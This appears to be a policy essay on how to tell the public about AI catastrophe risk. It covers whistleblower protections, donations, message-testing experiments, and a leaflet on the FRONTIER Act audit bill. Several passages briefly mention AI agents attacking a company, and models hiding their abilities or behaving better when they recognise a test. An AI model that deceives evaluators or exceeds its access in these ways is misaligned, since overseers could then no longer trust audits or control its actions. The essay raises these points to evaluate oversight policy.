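The signatories don't all agree. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Nate Soares of MIRI objects that the letter plays down the danger. He argues that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, nobody would keep it open while they discussed better oversight.

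In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him, and one, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A few days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly said they agreed.

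Coxon may not have prompted the essay, since Amodei had already signed the July letter and gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons. We can be more confident that the post reached a huge audience than that it changed any company's plans.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of a new model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026)). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Congress has not yet passed a law giving the government that power.

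### Which employees does the law protect?

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws didn't help the 2024 signatories, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

California's law for frontier developers goes further by forbidding them to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on weaker general laws. The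 protection applies to reports made to the authorities or within the company, and would not have covered a viral post like Coxon's. In the European Union, a general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, there are signs that such protections might attract supermajorities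 in the new Congress.

Even under a good law, employees would still face the problem of proving that they were punished for speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were not the reason and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Someone still at the company can't easily tell who is right, and may decide to keep quiet.

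### What does a donation achieve?

Giving money requires no rare skill or job at the right company, but a small gift doesn't go far. If a policy researcher costs her employer $150,000 a year, $100 pays for about 80 minutes of her time. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies more than half of the charitable money in the field, and Anthropic's newly rich staff may soon add a lot more. A small donor will probably do the most good by giving to work the big funders can't or won't fund, such as campaigns with a limit on each person's gift.

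MIRI asks for donations and names eight other organisations that accept them, including the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to smaller projects. MIRI thinks these organisations are doing useful work but doesn't estimate what a dollar achieves at any of them.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety modelled the cost-effectiveness of several training programmes, but it measured the benefit in years of research and did not estimate how much a year of research reduces the risk. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated how much spending reduces the risk in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and guessed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points,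 which, with 8.2 billion people alive, saves 82,000 lives in expectation at about $12,000 each.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health charities save a life for around $5,000. Some of them hand out bed nets against malaria, and randomised trials have measured how much the nets reduce child deaths. GiveWell's figure still involves judgement, but a donor can check whether the nets arrived and whether fewer children died. Nobody can check in the same way whether a donation prevented a catastrophe. A donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's cautious numbers and counts only people alive today should therefore fund bed nets.

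With other guesses she should not. The table shows the cost per life saved, again counting only people alive today.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone | $1 billion prevents 1% of such catastrophes | $1 billion prevents 0.01% of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $12,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| 5% (the surveyed researchers' median for a somewhat broader outcome) | $240 | $24,000 |

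Experts have at least been surveyed about the first column. The other two rest on guesses about what the spending would achieve, and at 0.01% bed nets are the better choice in every row. The table also assumes that the money helps. A donor who is 75% confident that an organisation lowers the risk, and thinks it otherwise raises the risk by the same amount, would need to double every figure. A donor who thinks regulation is the greater danger can give to a group that opposes it, but she will have no better evidence of what her money will achieve.

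Greaves and MacAskill favour spending on the long-term future because they also count everyone who might ever live. On their main estimate of that number, spending $100 this way does as much good as saving a trillion lives. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if later centuries are dangerous too, most of those people will probably never be born, so preventing one catastrophe is worth much less. Most donors will not settle that dispute before giving $50, but they can decide whether they would rather help people alive now or bet on a much larger future.

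### Who needs to hear about these choices?

A leaflet for every household should include at most one line on careers, because only about one reader in thousands would have a real chance of getting a job working on AI risk. That line might still be worth printing, since readers can pass it on. 80,000 Hours notes that someone who talks about her concerns may lead another person to take a full-time role. The details are better aimed at students in relevant subjects and at the experienced managers employers struggle to find.

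Advice about speaking up is for an even smaller group, the roughly 26,000 people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before signing an exit agreement, they need to know whom they can tell about their concerns and what they would give up by signing. Everyone else can only support or oppose the laws that protect these employees.

Donations belong in a general message, because anyone with a little money to spare can give. The message should make clear how much of any estimate of their effect is guesswork and what the same money would do against malaria, and some readers will then choose to fund bed nets instead.

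## What do experiments show when people are told of AI danger and offered an action?

A general message about AI catastrophe would tell readers something frightening. Most of them could respond only with small acts such as voting, donating or writing to someone. Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly with smokers, patients and other people whose own health was at risk.

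Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) is the best-known account of when such messages work. A reader first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor, she loses interest. If it frightens her, she then judges whether the recommended action works and whether she can carry it out, which psychologists call her efficacy beliefs. If these beliefs are strong, she tries to control the danger, for instance by booking a cancer screening. If they are weak, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject, deciding that the message exaggerates, or getting angry with whoever sent it.

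When a hazard is shared, efficacy beliefs also include beliefs about what a group can do. A reader may believe that a campaign could get a law passed but doubt that her own email would matter. Her doubt would be reasonable, since we estimated earlier that a call to Congress has about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of getting a bill enacted.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum, Justin Hepler and colleagues, pooled 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. It reports the effect as d, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts d to a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

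| Frightening messages | Effect (d) | Share of the comparison group that the average recipient outscores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.29 | 61% |
| With a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 67% |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 58% |

Fear messages that addressed efficacy were about twice as effective as those that didn't, as Witte's model predicts. But the messages that didn't address it still had a small positive effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired on average. So the evidence supports telling people what they can do, but it doesn't show that people who can do little are better off not hearing about the danger.

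Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) used stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. Six qualified. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). Six experiments are not many, but they deserve more weight than their number suggests because they measured what people did, not just what they intended to do.

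Most of this research concerns health measures that a person can take alone. A nurse can truthfully tell a patient that a vaccine will probably protect him, but a campaigner can't truthfully tell a constituent that her letter will probably protect anyone. If the campaigner exaggerates the letter's effect to keep her from giving up, he may get more letters, but he misleads her about what she needs to know to decide whether to write.

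Climate research is a closer comparison. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair et al. (2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Those that stressed how much various actions help the environment reliably led people to think the actions had more impact. But exercises in imagining the future did the most to motivate a broad range of acts, from driving less to volunteering, and messages about social relevance worked best for getting people to share news articles and petitions. Convincing people that an action is more effective may therefore not be the best way to get them to do it.

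### Which AI dangers do people say would move them?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

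Jobs ranked first, and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well because respondents can't call everything important, but it measures only relative appeal. Respondents had to pick a worst message each time they picked a best one, so some theme had to finish last even if all 18 messages would move people to contact their representatives. The researchers also offered no petition to sign. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less political action than one would expect from its score.

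With only three messages per theme, a single badly worded one can also lower the average substantially. In the mental health theme, one message about an AI therapist was so unpopular that excluding it raised the average to zero. Three sentences about extinction are a small sample of the ways to describe the danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own experience. Their ranking can't show which of these explanations, if any, is right. The first looks doubtful because the theme of weapons of mass destruction also reminds people of death, yet it did moderately well. Also, when 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a classic finding about reminders of death for a project published in 2022, they found no effect.

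The weapons result also complicates the claim that warnings of catastrophe are ineffective, since weapons built with AI could cause a catastrophe. People may find this kind of catastrophe easier to picture than a loss of human control because they already know what a weapon is.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends presenting AI's dangers in a particular order, starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then a real incident, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and then future catastrophes. The firm says this worked with conservatives and liberals, and with men and women. But its evidence comes from a few focus groups in July and August 2026, with no comparison group that heard the same points in a different order, so we can't tell how much the order mattered.

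### The British trial with a real petition

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a trial that included a real petition for AI regulation. It reportedly assigned 3,467 British adults at random to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On its mobilisation index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants reportedly signed the petition.

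A mobilisation index combines or rescales measures of how ready people are to act, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or necessarily that they were one-seventh as likely to act as readers of the top message. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 25% of people sign a petition after reading nothing about AI, 26% after reading about extinction and 32% after reading about environmental harm. An index that counted only the gain over reading nothing, with the best message set at 100, would give extinction a score of 14, even though its readers were about 80% as likely to sign as those who read about environmental harm.

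The number of people in each condition also limits how precisely the trial can measure differences. The group's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight conditions per country. If the British trial kept to that plan, each condition had about 430 people, and a comparison such as 32% against 26% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. A real six-point gap could then show up as no gap or as a twelve-point gap.

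It is also unclear how worry relates to action in this research. In its *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that Social Change Lab found AI-enabled warfare to be the greatest concern, and infers that it is the most likely to cause protest. That inference is wrong if people were most willing to act on environmental harm. People can be most worried about AI-enabled warfare and still be more willing to sign a petition against a data centre, because they may think they have some chance of stopping it.

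Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also found that negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulation. This result makes the high environmental score more believable. But someone who supports regulation because of AI's water use may want very different rules from someone who fears a loss of human control.

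### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination in hiring, as critics often say. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, and then asked how concerned they were about each kind of risk.

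The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI danger makes people worry less about another.

The experiments can't rule out that campaigners for different causes compete for news coverage and legislators' time. A newspaper has only one front page, and a parliamentary committee may have time for only one AI bill. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern, not action. Their results are compatible with the low mobilisation scores, since a headline can make someone more worried about extinction without persuading her that a petition would help.

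### What does a low score not mean?

A low score for extinction doesn't measure how likely extinction is or show that people disbelieve the warning. A reader who believes the warning but thinks her signature would make no difference could give the same answer as someone who thinks the risk is tiny.

Averages are also a poor guide to whether a message can start a movement. MIRI's march needs 100,000 pledges, or about one American adult in 2,700, so a survey of 1,063 people would be expected to include fewer than one of them. A message could recruit enough marchers even if it bored nearly everyone, or recruit none even if everyone mildly liked it. Averages are more useful for judging what might influence an election, because mildly interested people vote too.

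The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. ControlAI has won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians with warnings about very powerful AI. A member of parliament can propose an amendment, so she has much better reason than her constituents to think she can do something about the danger.

### The researchers want to mobilise people

The people who ran the two main message tests wanted to help campaigns. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and one of their co-authors works at Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns for political and charitable clients. In their paper, they argue from the start that at least part of the public must demand action on AI, and they propose using concerns about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the more extreme risks.

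Social Change Lab is equally open about its purpose. In its proposal, the group promises "actionable evidence that AI advocates and funders can use", and an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025) offers its research to a future AI safety movement. The group asked for $52,750, but it isn't clear who paid for the trial. Manifund lists the group's funders over the previous year, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund. The group's founder had worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

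None of this makes the results wrong. The extinction message came last, which a group worried about extinction would not have hoped for, and campaigners who favour that message have good reason to take the finding seriously. The environmental result better suits an organisation with climate funders, so an independent replication would be especially useful there.

Because of their purpose, the researchers ask what gets people to act, and they treat more action as success. A woman might sign a petition for audits of frontier developers because she has just read about job losses, even though the audits might do nothing for her job. She may still be glad she signed, but persuading her with facts that have little to do with the petition is advocacy in Bostrom's sense.

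### Is concern about loss of control steady or falling?

Evidence conflicts on whether public concern about AI has held steady. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has stayed at around 60% of the public in various polls, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey among others. But another claim attributed to Seismic is that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

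Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, but only in June 2025. A single survey can't show a two-year fall, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll. Unless that poll asked the same question in the same countries, the drop could come from the change in wording or countries. More people will say yes to "Are you concerned that humans could lose control of AI?" than will pick loss of control as a main worry from a list. The steady 60% has the same weakness, because it also combines different polls.

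We can't say which account is right without a series that repeats one question. Both predate the events of 2026, when AI agents attacked a real company and industry researchers said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Even with a reliable trend, we couldn't tell whether warnings work, because concern might have fallen further without them, or not as far.

### Do people do what they say?

LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or cut back because of recent warnings that it could threaten humanity. About a third of people aged 18 to 34 said this. The great majority of those who changed their use had cut back rather than stopped.

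Those answers are hard to interpret because the pollsters did not observe anyone's use of AI, and people are not very good at knowing why they changed a habit. In the King's College London survey, the top reason for limiting AI use was privacy and security. Someone who had started using a chatbot less for that reason might well agree, when a pollster mentioned the warnings, that they had also been an influence.

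In the same Opinium poll, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there are stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether. That is more than half of British adults, yet the London march in February drew a few hundred people.

A gap like this is normal. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions, and found that a fairly large change in intentions (d = 0.66) led to a much smaller change in behaviour (d = 0.36). Researchers who measure only intentions will usually overestimate how much a message changes behaviour.

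A citizen may also choose the wrong message. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of Extinction Rebellion's appeals on Facebook. People said a gentle and polite climate message would motivate them, but in the trial, which LSE says reached over 350,000 users, urgent messages did better. So did images of local flooding and wording that told people what to do instead of asking them. Trippenbach and colleagues also relied on people's predictions of which messages would move them, so their ranking needs a field trial, which might confirm it.

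*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies, with 14,779 British adults, that recorded both attitudes and actions. Participants rated their support for a petition and the organisation behind it on a seven-point scale, before and after a conversation with an AI model. The first study randomly assigned people to one of eight issues and one of five models. A pop-up then invited them to sign the real petition, which required their name and email address.

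Participants could also give the organisation part of their bonus, which ranged from £0.50 to £4, or earn money for it by clicking, at three pence a click up to a limit of £3 for 100 clicks. These measures separate people who tick "strongly support" from people who will do something tedious for the cause. A test of AI warnings could easily use the same measures.

As the paper's title states, the conversations persuaded people to act. But we should be cautious about treating a signature as proof of a good decision, because of how people were persuaded. One strategy led participants to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. Someone who signs to escape that feeling has acted, but may never have considered whether the petition would help.

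### Does anyone test whether people choose well?

By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a medical question faces a decision of her own. If she has chest pain and the chatbot tells her to rest, she can follow the advice or ring a doctor. A warning that chatbots often get such questions wrong could change what she does, and she would get most of the benefit.

Researchers can also test whether people make the right decision. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what they would do, with options ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Participants who used one of three AI models chose correctly less than 45% of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. The models did better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, so part of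 the problem was how people and chatbots communicated. A researcher could add a warning to this design and measure how it changes the share of people who choose correctly.

Whether a citizen should support the AI Kill Switch Act depends partly on what she values, so no panel of doctors can decide it. But researchers can test such decisions too. In *Voting Correctly* (1997), Richard Lau and David Redlawsk tested votes without having to say which candidate was better. They had people vote in a mock election after a campaign in which they could see only part of the information, then showed them full information about the candidates and asked whether they would still vote the same way. About 70% said they would.

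Medical researchers do something similar when they test decision aids, which are leaflets or videos about choices such as whether to have an operation. They ask patients what matters most to them, test what they know, and check whether their choice fits what they said mattered. The 2024 Cochrane review found that the aids made patients about 75% more likely to reach a well-informed choice that matched their values.

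No experiment on AI danger seems to have used a measure like these. The studies record concern, support or willingness to act, and a rise in any of them could mean that people understood their options better or that someone had pushed them. Useful facts about a bill should lead some readers to support it and others to drop their support, depending on what they value and whether they think the bill would work. If those facts led ten readers in a hundred to sign and ten others to decide against signing, the number of signatures would stay the same, although twenty people had made a better choice.

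## What would a decision-focused message about AI catastrophe contain, and would it work?

A leaflet can aim to help someone decide whether to sign a petition, whereas campaigners want to know which warning collects the most signatures. The best way to judge whether that is possible is to try it on a real choice, in this case what to tell a member of Congress about the FRONTIER Act. The bill, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require outside audits of frontier developers.

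Audits suit the exercise because it isn't obvious who would support them. Someone terrified of AI might oppose this bill as too weak, while someone who thinks the danger is mostly hype might support it to avoid something stricter.

### Who is deciding, and between what?

The audience in this example is adults, whether or not they worry about AI, in the district of a House Republican who hasn't taken a position, since a bill like this needs some Republican votes. They can ask the member to support the bill, oppose it, or support it only if the sponsors change something. They can also ignore the bill, and the leaflet has to present that as a respectable choice because it is the right one for many busy people.

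The designers would next list what citizens care about, starting with the chance of a catastrophe, delays to useful technology, the powers of their state, whether big companies gain an advantage, and their own time. The designers would then interview citizens to add anything they had missed.

One good way to interview people is to have them write the letter first. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024), in *Atlas of AI Risks*, asked 40 Americans to email regulators, requesting either a ban on particular uses of facial recognition or wider adoption of them. Together they named 18 risks but only eight benefits, and barely mentioned technical failures, which cause many recorded incidents. A leaflet based only on what people bring up unprompted would have the same gaps.

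The researchers then built an interactive guide that sets out risks, benefits and remedies for each use. In a test with 140 people, it gave a more balanced picture than a display from a database of AI incidents. That was easy to do, since an incident database records things that went wrong. The participants also found the guide more helpful for deciding, but that doesn't show they chose better.

### Which facts could change the choice?

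In medical law, a risk the doctor didn't mention counts only if knowing about it would have changed the patient's decision, however serious the risk sounds. A patient who sues her doctor for not mentioning a risk has to show that she would have refused the treatment if she had known, according to Merz (1991), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine*. Courts decide this by asking what a reasonable patient would have done.

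Merz, Fischhoff and two colleagues turned this test into a calculation in 1993. Their example was carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes. They simulated patients who would all want the surgery if it had no risks, but who differed in their health and in how much they minded various outcomes. For each possible complication, they worked out how many of these patients would decline the operation after learning about it. Only death, stroke and facial paralysis changed many decisions. A surgeon shouldn't hide the other complications, but she has to make sure the patient understands those three.

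We can do a crude version for the bill. Suppose that readers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 0.01% to 10%, with equal numbers of readers in each tenfold band, and that the bill is worth supporting for anyone whose estimate is above 1%. A third of readers then support it. Now give everyone a new fact:

- If it doubles their estimates of the risk, readers who were between 0.5% and 1% become supporters. That is about one reader in ten.
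- If it shows that the bill would do half as much good as they assumed, the threshold rises to 2%, and about one in ten stop supporting it.
- If it shows that the bill would make things worse, for instance by replacing a stronger state law, the whole third should stop.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a dull clause about state law can matter more than a frightening statistic. The table ranks eight facts by the number of readers whose decisions each might change, allowing for how long it takes to explain. The order is a guess, and interviews could show that it is wrong.

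| Rank | Fact | Whose choice it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The July text would stop states adding audit rules, but a November outline would let stricter state laws stand | Supporters who trust their state more than Congress, and opponents who want one national rule |
| 2 | The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, and only the largest companies need someone to judge whether the plan is adequate | People who assume that a dangerous model would fail the audit |
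| 3 | The company would choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that has produced false reports elsewhere | Supporters, who might ask for a change |
| 4 | The audit rule covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | People who oppose the bill to protect small firms |
| 5 | The House hasn't passed the bill, one sponsor is rewriting it, and it lapses in January | Anyone about to write, who may prefer to wait or to ask for an amendment |
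| 6 | A $10 million audit would be at most about 3% of a covered company's average yearly AI spending | People who object mainly to the cost |
| 7 | AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5%, with most answers between 0% and 70% | Readers close to their own threshold |
| 8 | A detailed account of how AI might take over | People who have never heard a reason to take the danger seriously |

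The clause on state law comes first because it can lead people to support or oppose the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post critical of the bill, reports that the sponsors' summary named laws in California, New York and Illinois that the July version would override. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so readers in Illinois have the most to lose. States would keep some powers under either version. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing decisions.

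Whether federal law should override state AI laws depends on the reader. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but opposed a three-year limit on state action, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

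The second and third facts come from the bill itself, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A company with a weak plan could pass its yearly audit by following that plan. The largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed assessor to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Some readers will find that standard sensible, while others will think that no benefit could justify risking everyone's life.

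Under the bill, an assessor that found an imminent danger of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Learning this may improve the bill's standing with a reader who thought of audits as paperwork, though she may be disappointed that companies' first audits wouldn't be due until a year after the law passes.

We have good evidence, though not from AI, on auditors paid by the companies they check. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The bill gives some protection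 against the same conflict of interest, although the company still picks its assessor. Neither side may have a financial stake in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and an assessor can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

Even independent AI auditors might not find the problems that matter. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Unlike smoke being measured for pollution, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

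Cost ranks low because the known figures barely measure it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, but that description isn't a cost estimate. The largest figure in the debate is for federal savings from overriding state AI laws. Schruers' group puts these at about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The 3% in the table is only an illustration for a company that has just reached the spending threshold.

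### Where does the story of an AI takeover belong?

The catastrophe itself comes last because most people who already have an opinion on the danger will not change it much after reading one more account, and a persuasive account takes a page or more. The leaflet could use that page to explain every other fact in the table.

The ranking changes for readers who have never heard why anyone thinks a chatbot could be deadly. If the account raised their estimates tenfold, everyone who started between 0.1% and 1% would begin to support the bill. In our example, that is another third of the population. If interviews show that most people think "AI risk" means cheating on homework, the designer should move the account to the top. Climate communicators had the same problem with people who blamed climate change on spray cans and so favoured the wrong remedy.

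Parts of the account also help readers judge the remedy, even if they already know the general argument. If a system could do its damage inside the company, before anyone outside had used it, an inspection at the point of sale would come too late, so it matters that the bill covers internal use. If a system could hide its abilities from testers, an audit might be falsely reassuring, and a reader could reasonably prefer a pause. One or two sentences on each of these points would be more useful than a vivid description of the end of the world.

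The leaflet should also give the range of experts' estimates, not just the most quotable one. According to AP, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That figure is easy to remember, but it is one person's estimate, and a reader can't tell whether "really, really badly" means extinction or something milder.

### A sample text

Here is a draft of the kind that a library or a local newspaper might print in December 2026.

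> Should you write to your representative about the FRONTIER Act? Some experts fear that advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control, while others think this is very unlikely. When researchers in the field estimated the chance of something that bad, the middle answer was 5%, but answers ran from 0% to over 70%. The bill would make companies that spend billions on AI hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. For the very largest companies, a licensed assessor would also judge whether the plan is good enough. The government could suspend a model that posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. Companies would choose and pay their auditors. In India, factory inspectors were more honest when the factories did not choose or pay them. The July version would stop states from adding their own audit rules, but one sponsor now wants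 to let states keep stricter laws. You might support the bill if you think some checking is better than none. You might oppose it if you think it would slow useful work or give people false confidence. You can also ask for a change, such as having the government pick the auditors. One letter will probably not decide the outcome, and it is fine to do nothing. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027, so you may want to check for a new version before you write.

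The draft is about 220 words and leaves out more than half of what we have discussed. Merz quotes two legal scholars who warn that too much detail in a safety warning can be counterproductive, because people have to read it before it can help them. Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues (2001) surveyed 71 patients waiting for the neck operation about what they understood and remembered, and note that people may take only the gist from information about risk. A reader who remembers only that "the company picks its own auditor" has still learned something useful.

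A leaflet can link to the remaining information, including the long account of how AI might take over. This would follow the model of Oregon's law on medical consent, which requires doctors to describe a procedure in general terms, say that it may have risks and alternatives, and then ask whether the patient wants a fuller explanation.

Courts have also applied the duty when patients refuse a test or treatment. In one California case, a woman refused smear tests for years, apparently without being warned of the risk, and died of cervical cancer. The draft doesn't say what would happen without the bill, so by that standard it should probably add that companies in most states could go on deciding for themselves whether to let an outsider check their work.

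### How could researchers test it?

The first step is cheap. In their essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Morgan and Fischhoff recommend asking members of the audience to think aloud as they read. This shows where the text confuses them, where they misread it, what they find missing, and whether the tone annoys them. Twenty readers in the district would probably expose most of the problems. For example, some might take "it is fine to do nothing" as a hint that the danger isn't real, and the writers would have to rephrase it and test it again.

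Then researchers can check what people have learned. Readers would mark each statement as true, maybe true, maybe false or false, or say that they don't know:

- The government would choose the auditors. (False)
- A company with a poor safety plan could pass its yearly audit. (True)
- The bill would apply to every business that uses AI. (False)
- Assessors of the largest companies would also look at models that the companies use only internally. (True)
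- Congress has already passed the bill. (False)

The middle options matter because someone who isn't sure whether Congress has passed the bill can look it up, while someone who is wrongly certain that it has will throw the leaflet away. So the researchers should count confident mistakes separately and treat a move from "true" to "don't know" as partial progress.

Neither step shows whether the leaflet helps people choose. To test that, the researchers need to know what readers value before they see it. They could ask how likely readers think a catastrophe is, how much they mind slower innovation, and whether they prefer state or federal rules. They would then randomly give half the readers the July clause on state law and the other half the November one, keeping everything else the same. If the leaflet helps people choose, readers who care about their state's powers should be more willing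 to support the November version, and readers who want a single national rule should be more willing to support the July version. Support among readers who don't care should be about the same for either version.

If all three groups respond alike, the leaflet is either failing to convey the fact or pushing everyone in one direction. With 400 readers per group for each version, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points. Half the leaflets should put the case against the bill first, because the order of the arguments can affect readers' judgments. Patients, for example, can view a low-risk treatment less favorably when they read about its risks after its benefits.

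As the last measure, researchers could offer to forward a real letter to the member supporting the bill, opposing it or asking for an amendment. Suppose that 10,000 people receive the leaflet, a tenth of them read it, and one in 20 of those writes. The member gets 50 letters, more than twice the number of calls that shifted votes in Michigan. But if 30 are in favour and 20 against, she learns mainly that her district is divided, and she may vote as she would have anyway. The leaflet would still have succeeded if the 50 people wrote what they would endorse after reading the whole bill.

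### Can anyone teach a subject on which the experts disagree?

The mental-models method starts from a diagram of what the experts know. Experts agree on nearly all of the diagram for radon, but they disagree about whether the risk of AI catastrophe is negligible or overwhelming, so a critic may ask whose diagram the leaflet would be based on.

However, experts can agree on a structure without agreeing on the numbers. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2017) drew a diagram of the steps by which self-improving software might lead to a catastrophe and the points at which people might intervene. A sceptic can accept the diagram and still insist that one of the steps is nearly impossible. Most of what a constituent needs to know comes from fields other than AI, since lawyers can say what the bill covers and economists know something about auditors. Only one sentence of the draft deals with the disagreement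 over the size of the risk.

The objection is stronger when it comes to whether the audits would work. Readers need to know this most, and the leaflet's writers can only acknowledge that evidence from Indian factories is a poor substitute for knowing it.

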